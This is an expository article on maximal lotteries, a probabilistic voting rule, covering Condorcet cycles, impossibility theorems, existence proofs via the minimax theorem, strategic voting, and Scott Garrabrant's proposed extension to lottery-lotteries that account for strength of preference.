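# Maximal lotteries: Garrabrant's case for a probabilistic voting rule, and its use in aggregating human values

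## Why majority voting runs into trouble

Voting theory is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. With two candidates, the one preferred by more voters wins. With three or more, majority preferences can form a cycle, where most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so majority preference doesn't determine a winner. Every rule that always names one certain winner also breaks, in some elections, a requirement that most people would take for granted. A maximal lottery instead picks the winner at random, with odds such that no other random draw among the candidates beats it in a majority comparison.

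Germain Kreweras described the rule in a 1965 paper. Peter Fishburn arrived at it independently and studied it at much greater length in 1984, and theorists now often attach his name to it, as in Felix Brandt's talk *Fishburn's Maximal Lotteries* (2023). Brandt, Florian Brandl and their co-authors later worked out much of its theory. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant first heard of the rule from Jessica Taylor and argued for it on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In *Voting Theory Introduction*, Garrabrant (2022) called it "the best voting system you've probably never heard of". That post and three more, "Maximal Lotteries", "Maximal Lottery-Lotteries" and "Open Problem in Voting Theory", are all dated 17 October 2022 on LessWrong's *Voting Theory* page. The sequence is about voting and ends with a revised rule that also counts how strongly voters prefer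 one candidate to another. A separate post outside the sequence, *Maximal lotteries for value learning*, suggests that an AI could use maximal lotteries when it is unsure what its user wants.

### Majority cycles

Suppose three voters rank three candidates, a, b and c. The first voter ranks them a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. The first and third voters prefer a to b, so a beats b 2–1. The first and second prefer b to c, so b beats c 2–1. But the second and third prefer c to a, so c beats a 2–1. The majority's preferences form a cycle, called a majority cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

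Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters would prefer the same other candidate. Now suppose a wins and b then withdraws. c beats a 2–1, although no voter has changed their mind about either of them. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem generalizes this problem. In Garrabrant's loose summary, the arrival of a third candidate can always change the winner between two others.

Majority votes don't normally produce a cycle. Often one candidate beats every other in one-on-one votes, especially when few candidates stand. Theorists call this candidate the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who recognized in 1785 that there may not be one. But a voting rule must also give an answer when there is a cycle, and that answer affects elections without one.

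### Four criteria

Garrabrant judges voting rules by four criteria.

- *Condorcet criterion.* If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate should win. For example, if 13 of 21 voters prefer c to a, 11 prefer c to b and 14 prefer c to d, then c should win, even if only six voters put c first.
- *Consistency*, also known as reinforcement. If two separate electorates give the same result, the combined electorate should give it too. If the north of a city elects a, and the south elects a by the same rule, the whole city should elect a.
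- *Participation.* No voter should be worse off for having voted. If b wins without Ann's ballot, and Ann prefers b to c, her ballot must not hand the election to c.
- *Clone independence.* Clones are candidates who stand next to each other in every voter's ranking, and adding some should not change the chances of anyone else. Plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, fails here: if 60 of 100 voters prefer y to x, y wins, but if a near-copy of y enters and takes half of those 60 votes, x wins with 40.

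### Condorcet against consistency

H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no voting rule of the usual, non-random kind satisfies both the Condorcet criterion and consistency. Their proof needs three candidates and 13 voters. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) reduced the number of voters to eight using a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a large set of logical conditions can all hold together. Eight is the minimum, because they also built a rule that satisfies both criteria for seven or fewer voters, though it is artificial and treats the candidates unequally. If a rule must treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, the two criteria conflict with as few as five voters.

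For nine voters there is a proof, which Keyvan Kardel found, that anyone can check by hand. It divides the voters into two groups.

| Group | Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | a, b, c |
| First | 2 | b, c, a |
| First | 2 | c, a, b |
| Second | 2 | a, c, b |
| Second | 1 | c, a, b |

The first group is the majority cycle with every voter doubled. The rule has to elect somebody, so suppose it elects a. (If it elects b or c, the same argument works with the candidates renamed.) In the second group, a beats c 2–1 and beats b 3–0, so a is the Condorcet winner and must win. Since both groups elect a, consistency requires that all nine voters together elect a. But among the nine, c beats both a and b 5–4, so the Condorcet criterion requires that c win, which contradicts consistency.

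The problem starts with the first group. Its six voters seem evenly split among the three candidates, but they prefer c to a by 4–2, so a rule that elects a has to override that majority. This causes a contradiction only when the second group is added, because its slight preference for a over c is too small to cancel the first group's majority. Declaring a tie in the first group doesn't help, because the theorem also covers rules that can return several joint winners. For those rules, consistency requires that a candidate who is among the winners in both groups also be among the winners when the groups are combined.

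### The no-show paradox

Participation also conflicts with the Condorcet criterion, but under a narrower condition. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, any rule that always names a single winner and always elects the Condorcet winner will in some election give a voter a worse result than if they had not voted, which is called the no-show paradox. Moulin's proof uses 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues report that later work reduced this to 12 and that no proof with fewer voters exists.

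Moulin also found that with exactly three candidates, the rule known as maximin satisfies both the Condorcet criterion and participation, provided ties are broken in a fixed order. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst margin against any rival is highest, where the margin of x over y is the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. With three candidates, this is the rule Condorcet proposed, which disregards the weakest majority when the majorities form a cycle. Brandt and colleagues proved that, among rules that depend only on the proportions of voters with each ranking, any three-candidate rule that elects Condorcet winners and avoids the paradox must choose its winner from among maximin's.

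Garrabrant observed that neither consistency nor participation implies the other, but that basically every seriously proposed rule satisfies both or neither. He added that he was no expert on the field. Maximin with three candidates is an exception, since it satisfies participation but must fail consistency when there are eight or more voters. His observation is still a fair guide for larger elections.

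### What the familiar rules give up

Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary and opponent, proposed a rule based on points. Under the Borda count, a candidate gets no points from a voter who ranks them last, one point from a voter who ranks them second to last, and so on, and the candidate with the highest total wins. This rule satisfies consistency because combining two electorates adds their points together. It satisfies participation because a ballot that ranks b above c always adds more to b's total than to c's.

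The Borda count gives up the Condorcet criterion. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 21 voters. Three rank the candidates a, b, c, d; five rank them a, c, b, d; seven rank them b, d, c, a; and six rank them c, b, d, a. Here c beats every rival one-on-one, yet b wins the Borda count with 44 points to c's 38. Borda would reply that b loses to c by only one vote and beats d by 21 to 0, and that the size of a victory should count. The dispute is still open, with Michael Dummett and Donald Saari siding with Borda and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams with Condorcet.

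Other scales of points do no better, as an example with five voters shows. Two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, and the other three rank them b, a, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Then a beats both rivals 3–2. But a and b each come first twice, second twice and last once, so every scale gives them equal totals, and a cannot be the sole winner. Brandt and colleagues credit this example to Florian Grundbacher. It matters because Young proved in 1975 that, among rules that use only rankings, treat voters and candidates alike, and never let a negligible group overturn an overwhelming one, only points-based rules are consistent.

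The Borda count also fails clone independence, but here a clone helps the candidate it resembles. If three voters prefer x to y and two prefer y to x, x wins. Add z, whom everyone ranks just below y, and y wins with seven points to six for x and two for z.

Ranked pairs, by contrast, satisfies the Condorcet criterion and clone independence, so by the theorems above it must fail consistency and, with four or more candidates, participation. It lists the one-on-one majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts them in that order, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The candidate at the top of the resulting order wins. Garrabrant also finds Condorcet rules of this sort "kind of ugly" in the way they manipulate a web of margins.

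Instant runoff fails the most criteria. It is the voting reform with real political momentum in the United States, where people call it ranked choice voting. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to the next candidate on each, and repeats until someone has a majority. Suppose six voters rank the candidates a, b, c, five rank them b, c, a, and seven rank them c, b, a. Candidate b has the fewest first places and is eliminated, b's five ballots pass to c, and c beats a 12–6. But b was the Condorcet winner, preferred to a by 12–6 and to c by 11–7. Now suppose two of the six voters who rank a first stay home. Then a is eliminated, a's four remaining ballots pass to b, and b beats c 9–7. The two who stayed home prefer b to c, so they got a better result by not voting. Instant runoff also fails consistency. Garrabrant credits it with clone independence and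 simplicity, and still ranks it above plurality.

### The assumption Garrabrant drops

Garrabrant starts from a wider idea of a voting system than most theorists use. For him the input is an electorate in which each voter has a utility function, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that record how strongly the voter prefers one outcome to another. The output is a lottery, a probability distribution over candidates from which one winner is drawn. Against this background, he says, voting theorists usually make four assumptions:

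1. The number of candidates is finite.
2. The rule uses only the order in which each voter ranks the candidates, possibly with ties.
3. The result gives a single candidate probability 1.
4. The electorate is a finite list of voters, each with equal weight.

Garrabrant also assumes throughout that only the share of voters with each preference matters, not their absolute number, and he knows of no serious proposal that violates this. Of the other four assumptions, theorists most often relax the second. Approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable, and range voting, in which they score the candidates, both relax it. A small group works without the third, almost nobody gives up the first, and the fourth hardly matters.

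Dropping the second assumption, so that the rule can use strength of preference as well as rankings, would not remove the conflict. In a comment under his post, Garrabrant bet that the Condorcet criterion and consistency would still conflict for rules without randomness, even if those rules could use the voters' full utility functions. The nine-voter argument proves him right. Whatever utility functions fit the nine voters' rankings, the rule must still elect somebody in the first group, and the one-on-one counts don't change.

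The argument depends on the first group having a certain winner, so Garrabrant first drops the third assumption and keeps the other two for now. If the rule can resolve the cycle with an even draw among a, b and c, the first group's result differs from the second group's, which is a for certain, and consistency no longer restricts the result for all nine voters together. Randomness alone is not enough, however. Random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, satisfies consistency, but a Condorcet winner can lose the draw.

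## How a maximal lottery is found and what it guarantees

A rule that picks winners at random can still satisfy the Condorcet criterion if it sets the odds by a kind of majority vote between lotteries, like an ordinary majority vote between two candidates.

### Majority votes between lotteries

Take two lotteries, A and B. Draw a candidate from each, then draw a voter at random and ask which of the two candidates that voter prefers. The voter may prefer A's candidate, prefer B's, or be indifferent, for example because both draws gave the same person. A *dominates* B if

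P(voter prefers A's candidate) ≥ P(voter prefers B's candidate).

A *maximal lottery* is a lottery that dominates every other lottery.

The same condition can also be stated in terms of margins. Let p(x) be x's chance in A, q(y) be y's chance in B, and m(x, y) be the margin of x over y. A's expected margin over B is the sum of p(x) · q(y) · m(x, y) over all pairs of candidates, and A dominates B when this sum is at least zero. The sum is an average of A's expected margins over the individual candidates, weighted by their chances in B, so if no single candidate beats A, no lottery does.

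This calculation uses only the voters' rankings, but the size of each majority matters. In Kreweras's 1965 version, a narrow majority counted as much as an overwhelming one. Fishburn's definition covers both versions, and Garrabrant uses the one with margins.

### An example with 12 voters

In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandt and Brandl (2022) give an example in which four voters rank the candidates a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and five rank them c, a, b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

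| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 9–3 | 1/2 |
| b against c | 7–5 | 1/6 |
| c against a | 8–4 | 1/3 |

Call the unknown chances p(a), p(b) and p(c). No candidate may beat the lottery, which gives three conditions:

- Against a, the lottery gains when it draws c and loses when it draws b, so p(c)/3 must be at least p(b)/2.
- Against b, it gains from a and loses from c, so p(a)/2 must be at least p(c)/6.
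- Against c, it gains from b and loses from a, so p(b)/6 must be at least p(a)/3.

So p(c) is at least 1.5 times p(b), p(b) is at least twice p(a), and p(a) is at least a third of p(c). The product of these three factors is 1, so all three conditions must be equalities. The only solution is 1/6 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/2 for c. Each candidate then ties with the lottery. Against a, for instance, the lottery gains 1/2 × 1/3 and loses 1/3 × 1/2.

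In any cycle of three candidates, each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to the margin between the other two. Nine of the 12 voters prefer a to b, yet b is twice as likely as a to win, because b beats c, the most likely winner, while a loses to c.

With more candidates, a computer can find the lottery quickly by linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems of inequalities. Brandt and Brandl also describe a physical procedure that approaches it. The procedure starts with an urn full of balls, each labelled with a candidate. In each round, a random voter draws two balls. The candidate this voter prefers wins the round, and the voter writes the winner's name on the other ball and puts both back. Occasionally a random ball gets a random new label. With enough balls and rare enough random relabelling, the share of rounds that each candidate wins settles close to a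 maximal lottery.

### Why there is always a maximal lottery

Dominance between lotteries can form a cycle, just as majorities between candidates can, so it isn't obvious that any lottery dominates all the others. Garrabrant's proof uses a game in which Alice and Bob each choose a candidate without seeing the other's choice. Alice's payoff is the margin of her candidate over Bob's, and Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. Either player may choose at random, so a strategy is a lottery.

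John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every two-player game of this kind with finitely many choices has a value. Alice has a strategy that earns her at least that value on average whatever Bob does, and Bob has a strategy that holds her average payoff to at most that value whatever she does. Here the players' positions are identical, so whatever Alice can guarantee herself, Bob can too. If the value were positive, both could guarantee a positive payoff, which is impossible because the payoffs add up to zero. If it were negative, each could hold the other below zero, which is impossible for the same reason. So the value is zero, and Alice has a maximal lottery, meaning one whose expected margin over every candidate is at least zero.

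Garrabrant then proposes that the Democrats and Republicans play this game for real, a plan he confirmed was a joke when a reader objected. Under the plan, the United States would abolish third parties, increase polarization until both parties cared only about winning, and cut turnout until a single random voter decided the election.

### Condorcet winners and combined electorates

Garrabrant argues that maximal lotteries satisfy the Condorcet criterion. Let c be a Condorcet winner, and suppose a maximal lottery elects someone else with probability r.

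1. Whenever the lottery draws somebody else, more than half of the voters prefer c. So if r is above zero, a random voter prefers c to the draw with probability greater than r/2.
2. The lottery dominates c, so a random voter must be at least as likely to prefer the draw to c. That probability is therefore also greater than r/2.
3. Together the two probabilities exceed r. But a voter can only prefer one to the other when the draw is not c, which happens with probability r. So r must be zero, and c wins for certain.

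To show consistency, suppose lottery A is maximal in both the north and the south of a city, and let B be any other lottery. A random voter from the city comes from either the north or the south, and in both cases is at least as likely to prefer a draw from A to a draw from B as the reverse. This is therefore also true for the city as a whole, so A is maximal for the city.

Ties complicate this slightly. The three-voter cycle from the previous section has only one maximal lottery, an even draw. The same is true of a second electorate whose three voters hold the reverse rankings. If the two electorates are combined, every margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal. The even draw is still one of them, but a poorly chosen tie-breaking rule could select another.

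Such ties are rare. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved in 1997 that there is exactly one maximal lottery if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between candidates. An even number of voters can also give a unique lottery, as in the 12-voter example. When it doesn't, an arbitrarily small change in the shares of voters can break the tie.

### The only rule of its kind

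In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) proved that maximal lotteries is the only rule that satisfies two conditions. Their theorem applies to rules that take the share of voters with each strict ranking and return a set of acceptable lotteries, usually just one.

- *Population-consistency.* If a lottery is acceptable to two electorates, it is acceptable to any combination of them.
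- *Composition-consistency.* If some candidates are clones, the rule can first treat them as one candidate and then divide that candidate's chance among them, in the proportions it would use if only the clones were standing.

The second condition is stronger than clone independence, which doesn't restrict how the clones share their chance. Suppose three clones replace c in the 12-voter example, and the voters' preferences among the clones form an evenly balanced cycle. Each clone then gets 1/6, a third of c's 1/2, while a and b keep their 1/6 and 1/3.

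The theorem states that a probabilistic social choice function satisfies both conditions if and only if it returns exactly the maximal lotteries. The definition of such a function carries several further requirements:

- The function must work for every finite set of candidates from an infinite supply.
- It must always return at least one lottery, and any mixture of two acceptable lotteries must be acceptable.
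- It must be continuous: if a sequence of electorates approaches a limit and their acceptable lotteries do too, the limiting lottery must be acceptable to the limiting electorate.
- If there are two candidates and everyone prefers the same one, that candidate must win for certain.
- Arbitrarily close to any electorate there must be one with a single acceptable lottery.

Garrabrant cites this paper for a different version of the result, that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion, consistency and clone independence. The paper includes that version as a remark, with the same background requirements. These requirements matter because a rule that accepts every lottery in every election also satisfies population-consistency and composition-consistency. Either of the last two background requirements excludes that rule.

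In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) adapted the theorem to finite numbers of voters rather than shares of voters. Their version requires an infinite supply of candidates, because if only five candidates could ever exist, another rule would satisfy both conditions while accepting some lotteries that aren't maximal. They also show that neither population-consistency nor composition-consistency is enough alone. Random dictatorship satisfies only the first, and cubing all the margins before computing the lottery gives a rule that satisfies only the second. No non-random rule satisfies both population-consistency and clone independence.

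### Whether voting can hurt the voter

Maximal lotteries do not satisfy the participation criterion as Garrabrant defines it, although Garrabrant also claims that they do. The criterion requires that adding a voter to the electorate never lower that voter's expected utility over the possible winners.

Suppose nine voters form a balanced cycle, with three ranking the candidates a, b, c, three b, c, a, and three c, a, b. The maximal lottery gives each candidate a 1/3 chance of winning. A tenth voter then ranks them a, b, c. Now a beats b 7–3, b beats c 7–3, and c beats a 6–4, so the lottery becomes 0.4 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.4 for c. If the tenth voter's utilities are 1 for a, 0.9 for b and 0 for c, their expected utility falls from (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.633, to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Their vote raises the chances of their favourite and least favourite equally, and lowers the chance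 of b, whom they like nearly as much as a. A tenth voter with this ranking does better by not voting if they value b more than halfway up from c to a.

Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) proved in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* that with at least four candidates and 12 voters, no rule based on rankings satisfies both the Condorcet criterion and participation in this sense, even if it randomizes.

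Maximal lotteries do satisfy a weaker form of participation. If one winner is drawn from the lottery with a voter's ballot included and another from the lottery without it, the voter is at least as likely to prefer the first winner as the second. In the ten-voter example, the tenth voter prefers the first winner with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise both draws give the same candidate.

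*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) gives a proof only a few lines long. Let P be the maximal lottery when the voter takes part, and Q the maximal lottery when they don't. Each person's preference for P over Q is measured as the probability that they prefer the option drawn from P minus the probability that they prefer the option drawn from Q.

1. Added over everyone, including the voter, these numbers come to at least zero, because P is maximal for the full electorate.
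2. Added over everyone else, they come to at most zero, because Q is maximal for the others.
3. The difference between the two totals is the voter's own number, so it is at least zero.

The proof also works for a group that votes together, if its members' numbers are added up. The paper also shows that any rule based on rankings must return maximal lotteries if it satisfies the Condorcet criterion and this group form of participation, and depends only on the share of voters with each ranking.

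The value of the weaker guarantee depends on whether people judge lotteries this way. One argument for judging them this way is that a voter then picks the lottery they are less likely to regret. But *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) shows that such preferences can be inconsistent. If a voter ranks four candidates a, b, c, d from best to worst, then by this comparison an even draw between b and c is as good as an even draw between a and d, which is as good as b for certain. Yet b for certain is better than an even draw between b and c. For a voter who maximizes expected utility, the ten-voter example is still a reason not to vote.

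### Leaving elections to chance

Garrabrant answers the likely objection to a random draw in an election by saying that the rule usually doesn't need one, because a Condorcet winner wins for certain. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker measured how often a draw is needed in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, a 2018 conference paper. For each combination of 5, 11 or 21 candidates and 5, 51 or 501 voters, they generated 100,000 random electorates, treating every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings as equally likely. With 501 voters, they found the following:

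| Candidates | One certain winner | Draw among three | Draw among five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% |
| 11 | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 30.9% | 47.8% | 21.3% |

Even with 21 candidates, an average of only 2.87 had any chance of winning. Real voters' opinions are less scattered than this model assumes, so the authors treat their figures as upper limits on randomization. They cite a review of 37 empirical studies that concluded majority cycles are possible but probably not widespread. Political elections with a few candidates would therefore seldom need a random draw, though a choice among dozens of options might need one much more often.

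When the winner is chosen at random, the probabilities can be very uneven. In another of their examples, 49 voters rank the candidates c, a, b, another 48 rank them a, b, c, and three rank them b, c, a. The lottery gives c a 94% chance, b 4% and a 2%. Kreweras's version, which ignores the size of majorities, would give each candidate a one-third chance, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer a to b.

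In their paper on consistency, Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing the US president by lottery would be highly controversial. They see more promise in small, recurring decisions, such as where a group of coworkers has lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. If the same lottery is repeated many times, each option is chosen roughly in proportion to its probability. A group could also avoid randomness by using those probabilities to divide a budget.

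### Strategic voting

Voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In an example from Brandt and colleagues' paper on incentives, two voters rank the candidates a > b > c, two rank them b > c > a, and one ranks them c > a > b. The maximal lottery picks a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. If one of the b > c > a voters instead reports c > a > b, the lottery picks c with probability 3/5 and a and b with probability 1/5 each. This voter's favourite, b, has the same chance as before, but a probability of 2/5 has moved from their last choice to their second, so they gain whatever their utilities are.

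This weakness provably comes with the Condorcet criterion. With at least four candidates and an odd number of voters, five or more, every randomized rule that satisfies the criterion sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences, if gains are judged by comparing random draws. For rules that depend only on the share of voters with each ranking, the result also holds for even numbers of voters from ten up.

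Brandl and colleagues showed in a 2018 paper that no single voter can gain by misreporting their preferences if there is a Condorcet winner, where gains are again judged by comparing random draws. But some voter can always gain if every candidate loses to some other candidate and each possible ranking has at least one supporter. So manipulation is mostly a problem in elections where the rule randomizes.

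A voter who maximizes expected utility can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, even when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters have the rankings a > c > b, b > c > a and c > a > b. Then c is the Condorcet winner and is chosen with certainty. If the first voter reports a > b > c instead, the majority preferences form a balanced cycle, and the lottery gives each candidate a one-third chance. If that voter's utilities are 1 for a, 0.1 for c and 0 for b, their expected utility rises from 0.1 to about 0.37.

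### Majority power and random dictatorship

Random dictatorship avoids this problem. A ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and then it elects the voter's first choice, so no voter gains by naming anyone but their true favourite. Garrabrant therefore doesn't rank maximal lotteries above random dictatorship in every setting. He suggests choosing between them by asking whether, if 51% of voters prefer c to d, c should win for certain, as under maximal lotteries, or with a 51% chance, as under random dictatorship.

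He connects the test to a view of democracy as a substitute for war, with votes standing for the resources each side could bring to the fight. Maximal lotteries match the result of a war that the stronger side would be sure to win, while random dictatorship matches one where each side's chance of winning is proportional to its resources. The analogy makes the choice clearer but doesn't settle it, since people who reject force as a basis for political power have no reason to copy either kind of war. The test does show how each rule treats a permanent minority. If the same 49% lose every two-way vote, they never win under maximal lotteries but win nearly half the time under random dictatorship.

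Garrabrant's point about bad actors favours maximal lotteries over random dictatorship. Under random dictatorship, a single voter who wants a terrible candidate gives that candidate a small chance of winning. A maximal lottery gives no chance to a candidate who loses to every other candidate one-on-one. If it did, removing that candidate and scaling up the remaining chances would produce a lottery that beats the original. Garrabrant also expects maximal lotteries to give voters higher utility on average, though he hadn't checked this.

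One reader asked Garrabrant for a compromise in which a 75% majority would win 95% of the time, and suggested applying maximal lotteries to a random sample of the voters. Sampling one voter gives random dictatorship, and using the full electorate gives the ordinary maximal lottery. With two candidates and a large electorate, a sample of nine voters meets the reader's target, but a Condorcet winner can then lose.

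## When strength of preference matters: Garrabrant's lottery-lotteries

Garrabrant has an objection of his own to maximal lotteries. He thinks that the Condorcet criterion, which they satisfy, sometimes requires the wrong winner.

### The anarchy example

Three voters want to choose one of themselves as leader. Each gets utility 1 from leading and 0 if either of the others leads. They can also choose to have no leader, which Garrabrant calls anarchy, and then each gets utility ε, a number between 0 and 1/3. Anarchy beats any leader 2–1, because the two voters who aren't leading prefer ε to 0. So anarchy is the Condorcet winner, and a maximal lottery picks it for certain. But if the three drew their leader at random, each would have an expected utility of 1/3, which is more than ε, so all three would prefer the draw to anarchy.

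Voters can't express this in a ranking. Each voter ranks themselves first, anarchy second and the other two joint last, whether anarchy is worth 0.01 to them or 0.99. If it is worth 0.99, anarchy is the best choice. Ordinary dominance also compares one drawn candidate with another. Even when all the voters prefer a random leader before the draw, two of the three would rather have had anarchy after it.

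One reader objected that utility 0 could be very bad. If the winner might torture the losers, the reader would choose anarchy over a two-thirds chance of living under someone else. This is a fair doubt about whether the example resembles real politics, but the logic still holds. Utilities only describe which gambles a voter would accept, and ε < 1/3 means the voter prefers a one-third chance of leading to anarchy. A voter as worried as this reader would value anarchy at more than 1/3, so the random draw would no longer be better.

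### Lotteries over lotteries

Garrabrant's revised rule treats every lottery over the candidates as a candidate. A *lottery-lottery* is a probability distribution over these lotteries. The rule picks a winner by drawing a lottery from this distribution, then drawing a candidate from that lottery.

To compare two lottery-lotteries, draw a lottery A from the first, a lottery B from the second, and a voter at random. Let v(A) and v(B) be this voter's expected utilities from A and B. The first lottery-lottery dominates the second if

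P(v(A) > v(B)) ≥ P(v(B) > v(A)).

A *maximal lottery-lottery* is one that dominates every other. Garrabrant conjectured that every electorate has at least one, which turned out to be false.

The rule takes into account how strongly each voter prefers one candidate to another, but it doesn't compare utilities between voters. Doubling all of a voter's utilities, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the result.

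Voters judge the inner lottery by its expected utility, so they can recognize that a random leader is better than anarchy. The outer draw is needed because a single fixed lottery usually loses to another one. In the anarchy example, 50/50/0 is the lottery that gives the first two voters a 50% chance each of leading and the third voter no chance.

- An equal split loses 2–1 to 50/50/0, because the first two voters gain.
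- 50/50/0 loses 2–1 to 0/60/40, because the second and third gain.
- 0/60/40 loses 2–1 to 40/0/60, because the first and third gain.
- 40/0/60 loses 2–1 to 50/50/0, which completes a cycle.

Any fixed split has this weakness, since two voters can always take the third's share or, if the third has nothing, the third can win one of them over by offering a larger share. The solution is to randomize over the splits, as an ordinary maximal lottery randomizes over candidates in a majority cycle.

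### Two new criteria

Garrabrant supports the revised rule with a criterion he calls *lottery independence*. Suppose a new candidate represents a fixed lottery over the existing candidates. Voters judge this candidate by expected utility, and if it wins, a draw from the lottery decides who takes office. The criterion requires that adding this candidate not change any original candidate's overall chance of taking office. This strengthens clone independence, since the new candidate is like a clone of whichever candidate the draw later picks.

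Ordinary maximal lotteries fail this test. In the anarchy example, a new candidate called "random leader" would beat anarchy 3–0 and each individual leader 2–1, so it would become the Condorcet winner and anarchy's chance would fall from 1 to 0. Where a maximal lottery-lottery exists, adding such a candidate makes no new lottery available, because the rule already considers every lottery over the original candidates.

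The revised rule also replaces the Condorcet criterion with a weaker one. Under the *lottery Condorcet criterion*, a candidate must win for certain if they would beat every other lottery one-on-one, not just every other candidate. Anarchy qualifies only when ε reaches 1/2, because below that two voters would each prefer a 50% chance of leading, and together they can outvote the third.

### The anarchy example as a Colonel Blotto game

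Colonel Blotto is a game in which two officers with equal forces divide them among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Garrabrant observed that finding a maximal lottery-lottery is a variant of this game. Each voter is a battlefield, and the utility a lottery gives that voter is the force sent there.

In the anarchy example, lotteries over the three leaders are ways of dividing one unit of force among three battlefields. One solution is to draw a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and give the three voters, in random order, these chances of leading:

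(2 − 2t)/3, (1 + t)/3 and t/3.

The voters' chances always add up to 1. If t is 1/2, for example, the chances are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Over all values of t and all orders, each voter's chance is uniform between 0 and 2/3.

A voter prefers anarchy to this draw only if their drawn chance is below ε, which happens with probability 1.5ε. So they prefer the draw with probability 1 − 1.5ε, which is more than 1/2 exactly when ε is less than 1/3.

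The draw also dominates everything else. Suppose another lottery gives the voters expected utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, which add up to at most 1 because anarchy contributes only 3ε in total. Each voter prefers this lottery with probability at most 1.5 times their expected utility from it, so a random voter prefers it with probability at most 1.5 × (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3, which is at most 1/2. This agrees with the solution that Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner published at RAND in 1950, in which an officer's force on each of three equal battlefields is uniform between zero and two thirds of the total.

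By symmetry, each voter ends up leading with probability 1/3 and anarchy never wins, which is the result all three wanted.

### Consistency and strategic voting

The revised rule fails the ordinary Condorcet criterion and probably fails consistency as well. Garrabrant first claimed that it satisfies consistency and participation, because it is just the maximal lottery rule with more candidates. He later withdrew the argument for consistency, because the north and south of a city could give the candidates the same overall chances through different lottery-lotteries, and the combined city might then give them different chances. This also undermined his conjecture that the revised rule is the only one that satisfies consistency, lottery independence and the lottery Condorcet criterion. He hoped to repair the conjecture with a weaker form of consistency or a stronger form of participation. His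 argument for participation also has a problem, because ordinary maximal lotteries don't satisfy participation in the expected-utility sense he uses.

Voters can also gain by lying about their utilities. Garrabrant explained that the rule sometimes takes so much from a voter that they are left indifferent, and misreporting their preferences can limit how much it takes. Another reader asked what the ballot would look like, since nobody can mark every possible gamble. Scoring each candidate is enough, because the scores determine the voter's preferences over all gambles. But under ordinary score voting, voters have an incentive to give every candidate either the top or the bottom score, and Garrabrant didn't know whether the revised rule would create the same incentive.

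### Majority blocs

Using strength of preference doesn't protect minorities from an organized majority. As one commenter observed, if 51% of voters score candidate a at 1 and every other candidate at 0, then a is certain to win, whatever the other 49% report. Everyone in the bloc prefers that result to any lottery in which another candidate could win.

The same commenter proposed a proportional version, which would consider only lotteries that every ballot rates at least as highly as random dictatorship. Suppose x% of voters score a at 1 and every other candidate at 0. Random dictatorship gives a at least an x% chance, so any lottery these voters rate at least as highly must too. In the anarchy example, only the equal split meets this condition, so the cycle disappears. The voting rule MaxParC, which the tool vodle uses, gives groups similar power.

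The cost, as with random dictatorship, is that a single voter can secure a small chance of winning for a terrible candidate.

### The search for an existence proof

In *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, Garrabrant proved that a maximal lottery-lottery exists if the rule may use only a finite list of lotteries. The proof uses the same two-player game as before, except that Alice and Bob choose from the list of lotteries instead of from the candidates.

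However, there are infinitely many lotteries over two or more candidates, and games with infinitely many choices may have no solution. If Alice and Bob each name a whole number and the larger number wins, no strategy is safe, because there is always a larger number. The usual way to prove that a solution exists is to show that the set of choices is closed and bounded and that payoffs change continuously. The set of lotteries is closed and bounded, but the payoffs are not continuous. With one voter, Alice wins outright if her lottery is slightly better than Bob's, ties if they are equally good, and loses outright if hers is slightly worse. Similar jumps occur in auctions, where a tiny change in a bid can change the winner, so Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat searched the literature on such games but found nothing they could apply.

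He also ran some computations. He took three candidates and three voters, and allowed only lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. These were the candidates' overall chances of winning:

| Grid | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 30 | 0.262 | 0.415 | 0.323 |
| n = 40 | 0.263 | 0.417 | 0.320 |

The chances barely moved, which he took as slight evidence that they converge as the grid gets finer. The lottery-lotteries themselves were complicated, and he suspected that they have a fractal structure. But two grids for one electorate are weak evidence about electorates in general, and even if the chances converge, the limit need not be maximal.

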